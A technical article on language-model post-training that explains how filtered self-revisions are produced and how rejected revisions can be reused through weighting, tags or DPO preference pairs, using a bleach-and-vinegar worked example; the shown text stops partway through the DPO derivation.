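# Using rejected revisions as negative examples instead of discarding them

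## How self-revisions are filtered and what is thrown away

Developers train language models in two broad phases. In pretraining, a model learns to continue text from a very large corpus. In post-training, it learns to answer people usefully and safely, which requires examples of good answers. Human writers can supply these, but they are slow and expensive. The model can produce them more cheaply by answering a prompt, criticising its answer and rewriting it. The developer then trains on the rewrite. The first answer is called the *original response* and the rewrite is called a *revision*. Some revisions are no better than the originals, so developers often use a *filter* to accept some revisions and reject the others before training. They usually then delete the rejected ones.

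### From prompt to training example

The procedure comes from *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), in which researchers at the AI company Anthropic set out to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harm. They began with a model that earlier training had made helpful but not careful, and with prompts that people had written to draw harmful answers from such models. One prompt asks for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi, and the original response names an app that can do it. The researchers then append a request for a critique, drawn at random from 16 written principles (the "constitution"), and the model replies that hacking someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal. Finally, they ask for a rewrite without the harmful content, and the revision advises against hacking the wifi.

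The last step is easy to overlook. The researchers cut out the middle of the conversation and join the revision directly to the prompt, as though the model had answered that way at once. They fine-tune on the joined text, which means that they continue training on this chosen set of examples. With 182,831 prompts and four rounds of critique and revision for each, they had more than 700,000 revisions, and they trained on revisions from every round, mixed with ordinary helpful answers. (A second stage, which used AI judgements about pairs of answers, followed.)

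The supervised stage had no filter. When Bai and colleagues read samples, they found that the critiques often contained inaccurate or overstated criticisms, yet the revisions were generally more harmless than the original responses. They also scored each round of revisions with preference models, which learn from human comparisons to rate answers, and found that harmlessness rose from round to round while helpfulness fell. An open replication, Hugging Face's *Constitutional AI with Open LLMs* (2024), had cruder failures with a 7-billion-parameter model. Some critiques missed plain violations of the principles, and some revisions opened with a preamble such as "sure, here is a revised response". A model trained on enough of those revisions will open its own answers the same way.

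Bad revisions can be filtered out with a preference model and a threshold, a language model judge, an automatic test, or a simple rule about length or format. Yin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) combine a few of these in *Recursive Self-Improvement via On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning*. Their model shortens its own solutions to mathematics problems, and a revision passes only if it is shorter than the original response, ends naturally, has a valid structure and reaches the correct answer. Filtering is easy in mathematics because answers can be checked, but most questions people ask an assistant have no answer key.

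Take a user who asks whether it is fine to mix bleach and vinegar for cleaning. The original response says yes, the two clean better together. This is dangerous advice, since the acid in vinegar releases chlorine gas from bleach. After a critique about physical safety, the developer samples three revisions:

- The *full warning* explains the chlorine gas and suggests dish soap and water instead.
- The *refusal* declines to discuss cleaning products at all.
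- The *one-line answer* reads, in full, "No, that makes chlorine gas."

The filter accepts the full warning and rejects the other two. Rejecting the refusal is correct because the user learns nothing from it and may mix the bottles. Rejecting the one-line answer is a mistake, because it is true, answers the question, and lost marks only for being short. A good revision that the filter rejects is a *false rejection*, and a bad revision that it accepts is a *false acceptance*. A filter that scored only harmlessness could easily make the second error here by accepting the refusal.

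### What it means to train on a text

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the program that runs it picks one. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Such products become tiny very quickly, so practitioners take the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum:

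$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the answer, $y_t$ is the answer's token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before that token. The *policy* $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, treated as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt, and $\theta$ is its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

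If an answer has four tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.4, its probability is their product, 0.036, and its log-probability is about −3.3. The highest possible log-probability is 0, which means certainty. Raising the answer's log-probability means changing the parameters so that the model is more likely to write it when given the prompt. If training raises the second token's probability from 0.2 to 0.25, the probability of the whole answer rises from 0.036 to 0.045. The probabilities at each position must sum to 1, so the other possible second tokens lose a total of 0.05. Lowering the answer's log-probability works in reverse, and the probability its tokens lose goes to other tokens at the same positions.

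The tool for both is the gradient, a list with one entry per parameter that gives how fast the log-probability changes as that parameter changes. A gradient step moves every parameter slightly:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \, w \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The learning rate $\eta$, a small number, sets the size of the step, and $w$ is a weight on the example. With $w = 1$, the update is ordinary fine-tuning and makes the text more likely. With $w = 0.3$, it still makes the text more likely, but by less. With $w = 0$, the example has no effect, and with a negative $w$, the text becomes less likely. Much of the disagreement about rejected revisions is over which value of $w$ to use.

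A training step on one example also changes the model's answers to other prompts, because all answers share the same parameters. A model that has learned to warn about bleach and vinegar will probably be readier to warn about bleach and ammonia. Developers rely on this, but it also means that a mislabelled example can make answers worse on prompts outside the training set.

### Hard filtering as a weight of one or zero

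*Hard filtering* is fine-tuning on the accepted revisions only. Write $A_i = 1$ if the filter accepts revision $y'_i$ and $A_i = 0$ if it rejects it. The loss, which training tries to make small, is then

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_i A_i \log \pi_\theta(y'_i \mid x_i)$$

where $N$ is the number of tokens in the accepted revisions. This is the loss that Yin and colleagues use for their shortened solutions, in slightly compressed notation. When the filter accepts nothing in a batch, they leave the term out for that step. Rejected revisions do not even count towards $N$, so the training run is the same as if the model had never written them.

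The indicator $A_i$ also discards information about accepted revisions. It gives the same weight of 1 to a revision that barely passed the threshold, an excellent revision, and one that was accepted by mistake.

A closely related method is rejection sampling, in which the developer samples many answers to each prompt, scores them with a reward model (a model that rates answers, such as a preference model) and fine-tunes on the best. Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls it one of the most widely used and least documented methods in the field, and reports that successful implementations have sampled 10 to 30 or more answers per prompt. Nearly all of the answers are therefore discarded. Lambert gives an example with five prompts and four scored answers to each. If the developer keeps only the best answer to each prompt, an answer that scored 0.6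 is kept because the others to its prompt scored lower, while an answer to another prompt that scored 0.7 is discarded because one scored 0.9. Depending on the selection rule, a rejected answer may be bad or only worse than another answer to the same prompt, and anyone who wants to reuse rejected answers has to know which.

Discarding rejected revisions is simple, but a better reason to do it is that it rules out a source of instability in training. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) gives the argument. Dropping the negative examples is a form of reward-weighted fine-tuning, in which each text is weighted according to its score and texts with negative scores get a weight of 0. Log-probabilities cannot exceed 0, so without negative weights their weighted sum, which is the training objective, cannot exceed 0 either. A negative weight removes this upper bound, because the text's log-probability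 can keep falling indefinitely and each fall increases the objective.

### Whose text is it?

The *reference model* is a frozen copy of the policy from before training, used to measure how the policy has changed. If the reference model gives the one-line answer a log-probability of −12 and the policy now gives it −10, training has made that answer about seven times ($e^2$) as likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, computes its loss from these differences in log-probability.

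Text is *on-policy* if it was sampled from the current policy and *off-policy* if it came from anywhere else. Lambert notes that usage varies. In reinforcement learning, "on-policy" refers strictly to the current form of the model, while people who work on preference training also use it for text from the checkpoint they started from. The strict sense is useful here because it counts revisions as off-policy even when the same network just wrote them.

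The reason is that the reviser samples from $\pi(y' \mid x, y, c)$, conditioned on the prompt $x$, the original response $y$ and the critique $c$, while the finished model will have only $x$. The two distributions over answers differ even though the parameters are identical. The full warning about chlorine gas may be very likely after a critique that mentions toxic fumes, but quite unlikely as a first reply to the bare question. Bai and colleagues widened the gap further by fine-tuning a pretrained model on revisions that a different, helpful model had written.

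The gap between what the model does with and without a critique makes accepted revisions useful, because training teaches the model to do in its first reply what it could previously do only after a critique. The same gap can make rejected revisions less useful. If the policy would hardly ever refuse to discuss cleaning products when it sees only the question, training against that refusal corrects a mistake it was unlikely to make. The refusal may have come from an overstated critique. Some newer methods avoid this mismatch by letting the policy write the text itself, while a second copy of the model, which sees a hint or the correct solution, supplies the target probabilities for each token. Lambert describes this as on-policy self-distillation.

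### How often the filter is wrong

Suppose a developer has 600 good revisions and 400 bad ones. The filter accepts 85% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones.

| | Good | Bad | Total | Share good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 510 | 120 | 630 | 81% |
| Rejected | 90 | 280 | 370 | 24% |
| All revisions | 600 | 400 | 1,000 | 60% |

Hard filtering raises the share of good text in the training set from 60% to 81%. However, it discards 90 good revisions and keeps 120 bad ones, which still get full weight in training. The 280 bad revisions it removes are not used again.

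The make-up of the rejected pile depends as much on the reviser as on the filter. If the filter stays the same but the reviser improves until 900 of the 1,000 revisions are good, the filter rejects 135 good revisions and 70 bad ones, so about two thirds of the rejected pile is good text. Rejection was fairly reliable evidence of a bad answer before the reviser improved, but now it is very weak evidence.

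Real filters can look worse than the one in the table. *Verifier-Harness Co-Evolution for Training-Free Self-Improvement on Open-Ended Tasks* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that revises each response once and shows the user the revision only if a scoring program rates it above the original by a set margin. The system trains no model, so the filter decides only what the user sees, but it makes the same kind of decision. On a set of writing tasks with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, a separate critic model that had taken no part in the filtering rated every original and revision. Of 158 accepted revisions, 99 scored higher than the original and 33 scored lower. Of 309 rejected revisions, 132 scored higher, 123 scored lower, and the rest tied.

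The results for accepted revisions resemble the worked example. For rejected revisions, whether the revision scored higher or lower than the original response was close to a coin toss. Rejected revisions scored slightly lower on average, so the drops in score were larger than the gains. The critic also makes errors, which will account for some of the disagreement. The results hardly changed with a larger model, Qwen3.8-27B, where 143 of 375 rejected revisions scored higher than the original response. The margin explains part of this, because a filter that rejects a revision unless it scores clearly better will reject many decent ones. That caution is sensible when choosing what to show a user, but it becomes a problem when somebody assumes that the rejected revisions are worse than the originals.

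### What a deleted revision could still teach

A correctly rejected revision is, most simply, an example of a bad answer to its prompt. With hard filtering, the model trains on the full warning and never on the refusal, so the refusal becomes less likely only indirectly, as the full warning takes a larger share of the total probability.

The refusal and the full warning are revisions of the same original response, and both remove the dangerous "yes", but the refusal also removes everything else. Comparing the two revisions shows that the failure lies in what the reviser did after deleting the bad advice, which is far more specific information than a low score provides.

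A rejected revision may also expose a critique that misled the reviser. Xu and colleagues give an example of a misleading critique from a mathematics question. The original response derived the correct formula, but the critique wrongly objected that the formula must not depend on $n$. The reviser then deleted the derivation and left only the answer. The filter accepted this revision because the correctness score rose from 0 to 1, although the answer had not changed. A bad critique can therefore lead to a false acceptance as well as a rejection, so we can't identify the faulty critiques from the filter's verdict alone.

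Assigning blame between the critique and the reviser is hard in general. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) points out that a vague critique can earn credit when the revision improves for unrelated reasons, and that a precise critique can lose credit when the reviser fails to carry it out. It therefore scores the critique together with the revision it produced. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) keeps a critique for training only if the revised answer is correct and a second check finds the critique relevant and useful. Each check returns 1 or 0, and the method multiplies the two scores. This is also hard filtering, applied to critiques, and it deletes the misleading ones.

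A rejected revision is useful as a negative example only if the filter was right to reject it. Of the 1,000 revisions in the table, the filter judges 790 correctly and 210 incorrectly. Hard filtering trains only on the 630 accepted revisions, 120 of which should have been rejected. A method that also uses the 370 rejected revisions trains the model to avoid 280 bad revisions, but also 90 good ones. This may get more out of an imperfect filter, or it may carry the filter's mistakes into the model more directly.

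## Keeping rejected revisions with a smaller weight or a label

A developer who doesn't trust the filter enough to train against its rejections can still keep the rejected revisions in the training set. One way is to give higher-scoring revisions more weight, so that rejected revisions count for less than accepted ones. Another is to put an "accepted" or "rejected" label before each revision. Both methods need only ordinary fine-tuning.

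### Why the weight is an exponential

*Reward-weighted regression* is fine-tuning on all samples, each weighted by an increasing function of its score. The usual weight is $e^{r/\tau}$, where $r$ is the score and $\tau$ is a positive number called the temperature. This formula follows from a goal with two parts: the policy should score well, and it should stay close to the distribution $q$ that produced the samples. Without the second part, the best policy would put all its probability on the single highest-scoring answer, however strange. The goal is to maximise

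$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \tau \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, q)$$

The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/q)$ over answers drawn from $\pi$. It is 0 when the two distributions match and grows as they separate. Moving the score inside the logarithm turns the goal into

$$-\tau \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) + \tau \log Z(x), \qquad \pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{q(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\tau}}{Z(x)}$$

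$Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities in $\pi^*$ sum to 1. It does not depend on $\pi$, so the best policy is $\pi^*$, the sampling distribution with high-scoring answers scaled up and low-scoring ones scaled down.

A developer cannot simply set a neural network's probabilities to $\pi^*$, but can fit the network to it by maximising the average of $\log \pi_\theta$ over answers from $\pi^*$. The available samples come from $q$, so each one needs a correction factor of $\pi^*/q$:

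$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\left[\frac{e^{r(x,y)/\tau}}{Z(x)} \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

This is fine-tuning with a weight on each example. In practice, developers estimate $Z(x)$ from the samples for that prompt or leave it out.

The method comes from robotics. Peters and Schaal (2007), in *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control*, used it to teach two simulated robot arms to follow a path. They built on earlier work by Dayan and Hinton that treats rewards as probabilities, so they had to transform every reward into a positive number, which ruled out negative weights.

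### What the temperature does

Suppose the developer samples a fourth revision for the bleach and vinegar question, a *long warning* that is correct but repetitive. The filter scores the four revisions 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1, and a hard filter would accept anything above 0.5. The two temperature columns and the hard filtering column show each revision's share of the prompt's total weight.

| Revision | Score | Hard filtering | $\tau = 0.5$ | $\tau = 0.1$ | Score minus average |
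|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full warning | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.875 | +0.375 |
| Long warning | 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.118 | +0.175 |
| One-line answer | 0.4 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.006 | −0.125 |
| Refusal | 0.1 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.0003 | −0.425 |

At $\tau = 0.5$, the full warning has a weight of $e^{1.8}$, or 6.05, out of a total of 13.55. At a very large temperature, all four weights approach 1 and the model imitates every sample equally, while at a very small one the best sample gets nearly all the weight. False rejections like the one-line answer are the reason for keeping rejected revisions. At $\tau = 0.5$, the one-line answer gets 16% of the weight, but the useless refusal also gets 9%. At $\tau = 0.1$, both get almost none.

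Many filters return only yes or no. The score is then 1 or 0, and an accepted revision gets $e^{1/\tau}$ times the weight of a rejected one. That is 2.7 times at $\tau = 1$, 7.4 times at 0.5 and 148 times at 0.2. Hard filtering is the extreme case where the ratio is infinite. A yes-or-no filter gives the one-line answer and the refusal the same weight, because it rejects both.

In the earlier example of 1,000 revisions, adding the rejected ones at a ratio of 7.4 lowers the weighted share of good text from 81% to 77%. Any positive weight on the rejected pile will lower the share as long as that pile is worse than the accepted one. But the rejected revisions add variety. If the filter regularly rejects short answers, the rejected pile may be the model's only source of good short answers.

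Prompts on which every revision failed need to be handled separately. If the developer divides the weights on each prompt by their total, $Z(x)$, four rejected revisions with a score of 0 get a weight of a quarter each. The model then trains on them with the same total weight as on any other prompt, whereas hard filtering would have skipped the prompt. Not dividing by $Z(x)$ avoids this, but it lets prompts with high scores dominate the training.

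### A small weight still imitates

A gradient step on the refusal, even with a weight of 0.09, makes the refusal more likely. Its probability can still fall overall, because the other revisions have larger weights and making them more likely leaves less probability for the refusal. If the reviser wrote the four revisions equally often, the target distribution at $\tau = 0.5$ lowers the refusal's probability from 25% to 9%.

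However, that cut is relative to the reviser, which had seen a critique. A policy that sees only the question might refuse 1% of the time. Fitting it to the same target would raise that to 9%, so the training would teach the policy a fault it hardly had. The penalty in the derivation keeps the policy close to $q$, which is the wrong reference distribution for revisions.

*Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) weights each token's loss by this kind of mismatch instead of by quality scores. It computes the weight from the ratio between the token's probability under the model in training and its probability under the model that wrote the data. Such a weight could identify text that only a critique would produce, but it doesn't measure the text's quality.

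Training directly makes the refusal less likely only if the refusal's weight is negative. Subtracting the average score on the prompt, here 0.525, gives the weights in the last column of the table. The refusal gets −0.425, but the one-line answer also gets a negative weight, −0.125, so training now makes a correct answer less likely. Centred weights like these are normal in current reinforcement learning. In *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026), all but one of the reinforcement learning methods take each sample's reward and subtract the average reward of the other samples for the same prompt. For the four revisions this gives 0.50, 0.23, −0.17 and −0.57, which are the values in the last column multiplied by 4/3.

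It matters where the subtraction happens. Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, subtract the average inside the exponent:

$$w = e^{(r - V(x))/\tau}$$

$V(x)$ estimates the average score on the prompt, and the difference $r - V(x)$ is called the advantage. Because an exponential is always positive, this method never trains the model to make a text less likely. Subtracting $V(x)$ multiplies all four weights in the table by the same factor, so their shares stay the same, but it changes how much each prompt counts relative to the others.

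If nine of ten attempts pass on an easy prompt and one of ten passes on a hard one, with $\tau = 0.5$, then without the subtraction every pass has a weight of 7.4 and every failure a weight of 1. The easy prompt therefore has about four times the total weight of the hard one. With the subtraction, a pass has a weight of 1.2 on the easy prompt and 6.0 on the hard one, and the two prompts' totals are nearly equal. On the hard prompt, though, the nine failures still have a combined weight of 7.4, more than the single pass. Peng and colleagues called the subtraction crucial in their experiments on simulated control tasks. They also capped the weights, because exponential weights occasionally become large enough to make training unstable.

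Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Clarify by Reinforcement Learning Through Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning*, show what a negative weight costs in theory. They drop the exponential and use the score itself as the weight, which would give the four revisions shares of 0.43, 0.33, 0.19 and 0.05. Their justification is that $u \geq 1 + \log u$ for every positive number $u$. Setting $u = \pi_\theta/q$ gives

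$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[r] = \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[r\,\frac{\pi_\theta}{q}\right] \geq \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[r\left(1 + \log \frac{\pi_\theta}{q}\right)\right]$$

The right-hand side is a weighted log-likelihood plus a constant, so raising it raises a lower bound on the policy's expected score. The derivation requires $r \geq 0$, because multiplying an inequality by a negative number reverses it. To make the gradient less noisy, Mukherjee and colleagues also tried standardised scores, subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. These scores can be negative, so the lower bound no longer holds. The error is still bounded, but that bound can be large once the policy has moved far from $q$.

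They trained models to ask clarifying questions in simulated conversations. They report better results than fine-tuning on the highest-scoring conversations or using DPO, and they attribute the improvement to keeping information that both alternatives lose when they reduce scores to a threshold.

### RISE: weighted training on a model's own failed attempts

*Recursive Introspection* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applied exponential weights to sequences of revisions. Its method, RISE, trains a model to correct its answers over several turns. The main experiments used Llama-2-7B, a small open model, and GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems (7,473 for training and 1,319 for testing).

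The model attempts a problem. If the answer is wrong, it gets a fixed message that says so and repeats the question, with no written critique, and then tries again. The model gets one attempt per problem in the first round of data collection and up to two in the second. If it still has not succeeded, GPT-3.5, a stronger model from OpenAI, reads the conversation and writes five more answers, and the best one becomes the last turn. An automatic checker scores each attempt 1 if it is correct and 0 if not.

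The researchers then fine-tune the model on the whole conversation. A failed attempt serves both as text to imitate, with a low weight, and as context for the next attempt. Unlike the Constitutional AI procedure, RISE keeps the failed attempt in the context, so the model practises correcting answers in the same setting where it will later have to correct them.

Qu and colleagues found that training with plain exponential weights favoured easy problems, where rewards were already high, so they centred the weights on the average over all attempts at the same problem. Their description of this step is ambiguous. They write that they centred "the exponentiated rewards", which could mean subtracting the average after taking the exponential, giving failures negative weights. But they also compare the step to advantage-weighted regression, which subtracts before taking the exponential and so keeps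 every weight positive. The order matters to anyone reusing the method because it determines whether training weakly imitates failures or makes them less likely.

The table shows the percentage of GSM8K test problems solved on the first attempt and by a majority vote over five turns. The model gets no feedback during the test on whether an attempt was right.

| Llama-2-7B | First attempt | Vote over five turns |
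|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.5 | 11.1 |
| After a warm-up | 32.9 | 39.2 |
| After one round of RISE | 35.6 | 50.7 |
| After two rounds of RISE | 37.3 | 55.0 |

The warm-up was ordinary fine-tuning on multi-turn solutions from a more capable model, and it accounts for most of the improvement on the first attempt. The two rounds of RISE mainly increased the model's gain from retrying, from 6.3 percentage points after the warm-up to 17.7.

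To test whether the failures helped, Qu and colleagues compared training on all the attempts, only the conversations that ended in success, and only the correct responses. Training on all the attempts worked best. Separately, the weighted loss did better than an unweighted one on later turns. Failures hurt performance when they were used without weights or conversation history. Llama-2-7B fine-tuned on single answers from GPT-3.5 scored 34.0% over five turns with correct answers only and 31.2% with incorrect ones included.

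This is evidence for keeping failures, but it does not transfer easily to a filter like the one in the bleach example. The filtered sets were smaller, as Qu and colleagues note, so some of the difference may come from the amount of data. A comparison using equal amounts of text would separate the two explanations. GSM8K also has an exact answer key, so the weights were almost never based on a wrong verdict. GPT-3.5 supplied the better answers. In a version without it, the model learned for one round from the best of 16 of its own samples. Llama-3-8B rose from 52.5% to 73.8% over five turns, but Mistral-7B rose only from 39.0% to 39.5%. Current models solve nearly all of GSM8K, so the differences between training methods now matter more than the scores.

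Results also depended on whose failures the model trained on. Mistral-7B reached 62.7% when it trained on conversations collected from the weaker Llama-2-7B, compared with 59.2% when it trained on its own. Llama-2-7B reached 45.2% when it trained on Mistral's conversations, compared with 50.7% on its own. Qu and colleagues suggest that a weak model has trouble learning from a stronger model's errors.

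*Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) also addresses the bias towards easy problems. It argues that full-strength updates on questions the model has already mastered add noise and slow down learning on unsolved ones, so it reduces the weight of mastered questions as training goes on. This rebalances prompts, as the centring in RISE did, but doesn't address how to treat a good and a bad answer to the same prompt.

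### Labels instead of weights

A wider comparison found that weighting worked rather poorly. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) trained models with 124 million parameters from scratch on 3.3 billion tokens, and an automatic scorer rated every sentence or line of the training text. The goals were less offensive text, less personal information, and Python code that follows the standard style guide. Reward-weighted and advantage-weighted regression both reduced the unwanted text only slightly and made the models noticeably less capable. A likely reason is that positive weights still teach the model to write the bad text.

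Filtering did much better at removing unwanted text, but on two of the three tasks it reduced capability more than any other method. The best overall method was *conditional training*, which keeps all the text at full weight and puts one tag before segments that score above a threshold and another before the rest. When the model is in use, the developer starts its output with the above-threshold tag. On the offensive-text task, the average toxicity score was 0.0141 with ordinary training and 0.0011 with conditional training. On code-writing tests, however, filtering matched or beat conditional training.

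For revisions, the tag $c$ goes between the prompt and the answer, and the model learns

$$\log \pi_\theta(c \mid x) + \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, c)$$

Training makes the refusal more likely, but only after the bad tag. With unlimited data and a perfect fit, the model's answers after the good tag would have the same distribution as the accepted revisions, which is also the goal of hard filtering. Any advantage of the tags must therefore come from how the model generalises. It can learn facts and language from the rejected text, as well as what separates the two groups. In the bleach example, the training data would include a safe answer with the good tag and a refusal to the same question with the bad tag.

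In Korbak's method the tags recur throughout a text, so a model could write the bad tag itself and then continue with the kind of text it marks. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), a later account of these experiments, describes preventing this by setting the bad tag's probability to zero when the model runs. The timing of the feedback matters more. On the personal-information task, models that had tags throughout training reached a score of 0.0013, while models that got feedback only in the second half reached 0.0018 (lower is better). Revisions usually enter training even later than that, after the model has learned from untagged text.

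Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel (2023), in *Chain of Hindsight Aligns Language Models with Feedback*, put a worse and a better answer to the same question into one training text. A typical example contains the question, the word "Bad" with the worse answer, and then the word "Good" with the better one. The model can therefore read the worse answer while it learns to write the better one. In use, the prompt ends with "Good" and includes no bad answer. Because the two answers are often similar, the model could do well in training by copying, so the researchers hid up to 5% of the earlier tokens to discourage it.

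In a test on summaries of Reddit posts, 75 human raters compared Chain of Hindsight with several other methods. Averaged over accuracy, coherence and coverage, they preferred it to single tags by 42.3% to 29.6% and to fine-tuning on good answers only by 44.0% to 28.2%, with the rest tied. An original response and its revision would fit the Chain of Hindsight format well, as long as the revision is actually better.

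### When the score is wrong

A scoring error affects hard filtering only if it moves a revision across the threshold. With exponential weights, every error changes a revision's weight, and a score that is too high by $\delta$ multiplies the weight by $e^{\delta/\tau}$. An error of 0.3 multiplies it by 1.8 at $\tau = 0.5$ and by 20 at $\tau = 0.1$. A low temperature therefore makes sense only if the scores are accurate near the top.

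Suppose the filter checks only for harm and gives the refusal 0.9 instead of 0.1. Hard filtering now accepts three of the four revisions, and the refusal gets a third of the weight. Exponential weights give the refusal 33% at $\tau = 0.5$ and 47% at $\tau = 0.1$. With centred weights, the error also raises the prompt's average from 0.525 to 0.725, so the long warning, a good answer that scored 0.7, gets a weight of −0.025 and becomes a negative example.

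Positive weights are most useful when a good revision is wrongly rejected. At $\tau = 0.5$, the one-line answer keeps 16% of the weight, whereas hard filtering deletes it and centred weights make the model less likely to produce it.

With tags, a falsely accepted refusal becomes a full-weight example of a good answer, just as in hard filtering, and the falsely rejected one-line answer becomes an example of a bad one. A single mistake probably does little harm, since the model trains on many other examples of each tag. Repeated mistakes of the same kind are worse, because if the filter keeps rejecting answers for being short, the good tag will come to mean "long" as well as "good", and developers who use that tag will get longer answers. In Chain of Hindsight, a wrong verdict reverses the example and trains the model to turn a good answer into a worse one.

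## Making preference pairs from accepted and rejected revisions

Weights and tags handle each revision separately, while a *preference pair* contains two answers to the same prompt, one marked chosen and the other rejected. Training raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, so a rejected revision can serve as the negative example. Critique and revision also leave the developer with the original response, so the same data can yield three kinds of pair, and each has a different effect on what the model learns.

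### Three kinds of pair

The most direct way to use a rejected revision is to pair it with an accepted one. For example, the full warning about chlorine gas can be marked as preferred over the refusal to discuss cleaning products. Training on this pair teaches a model that a safe answer should still explain the danger, but it doesn't teach the model to leave out the dangerous "yes", because neither answer contains it.

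The filter also rejected the one-line answer, "No, that makes chlorine gas." That was a false rejection, but it may still be right to pair the full warning as chosen with the one-line answer as rejected, because the full warning explains more and suggests a substitute. A pair only needs the correct order, which a filter can get right even when its threshold is wrong. However, training on this pair makes a correct short answer less likely and favours length.

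The developer can instead pair the accepted revision with the original response, with the full warning as the preferred response and "yes, the two clean better together" as the negative example. This pair teaches the model not to recommend the mixture, which was the purpose of the critique. The developer deletes the rejected revisions, as in hard filtering.

Sometimes the original response should be the chosen answer. Suppose a user asks about mixing baking soda and vinegar, and the original response correctly says that the mixture only fizzes and gives off carbon dioxide. An overstated critique then leads the reviser to warn of toxic fumes. Choosing the original over this revision teaches the model to keep a correct answer.

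Pairing a rejected revision with the original response as chosen requires evidence that the revision is worse than the original. Failing the filter isn't enough, because the filter only compares the revision with a threshold. The refusal failed, but it is still better than the original response, because a user who learns nothing is safer than one who has been told to mix bleach and vinegar. A pair with the original as chosen would train the model towards the dangerous advice.

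If the 309 rejected revisions in Xu and colleagues' writing tasks had been turned into preference pairs with the original as the chosen answer, the separate critic would have rated more pairs as reversed (132) than correct (123). A developer who wants such pairs should score both answers and keep only the pairs where the original scores clearly higher.

### Choosing the two answers

Most current systems build pairs from sampled answers without revising them, but the same decisions arise. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, had a model write four answers to each prompt and score them itself. They paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one and discarded ties. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes much the same method, except that a separate judge model scores most answers from 1 to 10.

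A pass/fail filter yields no preference pair for a prompt whose revisions all pass or all fail. If each of three revisions independently has a 63% chance of acceptance, about 30% of prompts produce no pair. In practice the share is usually higher, because revisions of easy prompts tend to pass together and revisions of hard prompts tend to fail together. *Q-Reflector* (2026) reports this loss for a model that judges actions in a graphical interface from screenshots taken before and after each action. Five answers to each of 880 inputs gave 559 pairs, so at least 321 inputs gave none.

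Judges often prefer longer answers, and a model trained on their pairs learns that preference. LLM-jp-4 therefore dropped any pair in which one answer had more than 1.5 times as many tokens as the other. On the bleach question, this rule would remove the pair of the full warning and the one-line answer. It might also remove the useful pair with the refusal, if the refusal is short. *Olmo 3* (2025), a family of open models, limited the length difference to 100 tokens in its chat data.

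Their judged pairs also contained too little contrast. They suspected that all the models writing the answers were too good, so they deliberately lowered the quality of the rejected answers. *Thomson* (2026) describes nearly the opposite choice, in which the rejected answer is the second-best candidate, or the trained model's own answer if that came third or lower.

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) found in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that the quality of the chosen answer mattered far more than that of the rejected one. They scored five answers to each prompt and trained an 8-billion-parameter model on different pairs. One of their tests was AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model compares the trained model's answers with a reference model's, with a correction for length. When the best answer was always chosen, the win rate was 36.5% with the worst answer as the rejected one and 33.6% with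 the second best. When the worst answer was always rejected, the win rate rose from 25.8% to 36.5% as the chosen answer improved.

A rejected revision may also be better than the accepted one in some respects. *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (2025) describes an instruction with six requirements. One answer meets four of them, and the other meets three, including the two that the first misses. If the first answer is chosen, the model may learn that those two requirements are undesirable. The paper proposes reversing the requirements that the chosen answer fails, so that the answer fully satisfies the edited instruction.

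### The DPO loss

The usual loss for training on pairs is DPO. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derive it from the same two-part goal as reward-weighted regression. The best policy has the same form as before, with the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ in place of the sampling distribution $q$ and $\beta$ in place of the temperature $\tau$. Solving for the score gives

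$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Any policy therefore implies a score for every answer. If preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, a judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))$, where $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$. The term with $Z(x)$ is the same for two answers to one prompt, so it cancels in the difference and nobody has to estimate it.

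Write $\Delta(y)$ for the policy's log-probability of an answer minus the reference model's. With $y_w$ for the chosen answer and $y_l$ for the rejected one, the margin between their changes is

$$m = \Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)$$

The DPO loss for the pair is the negative log-probability of the recorded preference:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(\beta m)$$

Its gradient has three parts:

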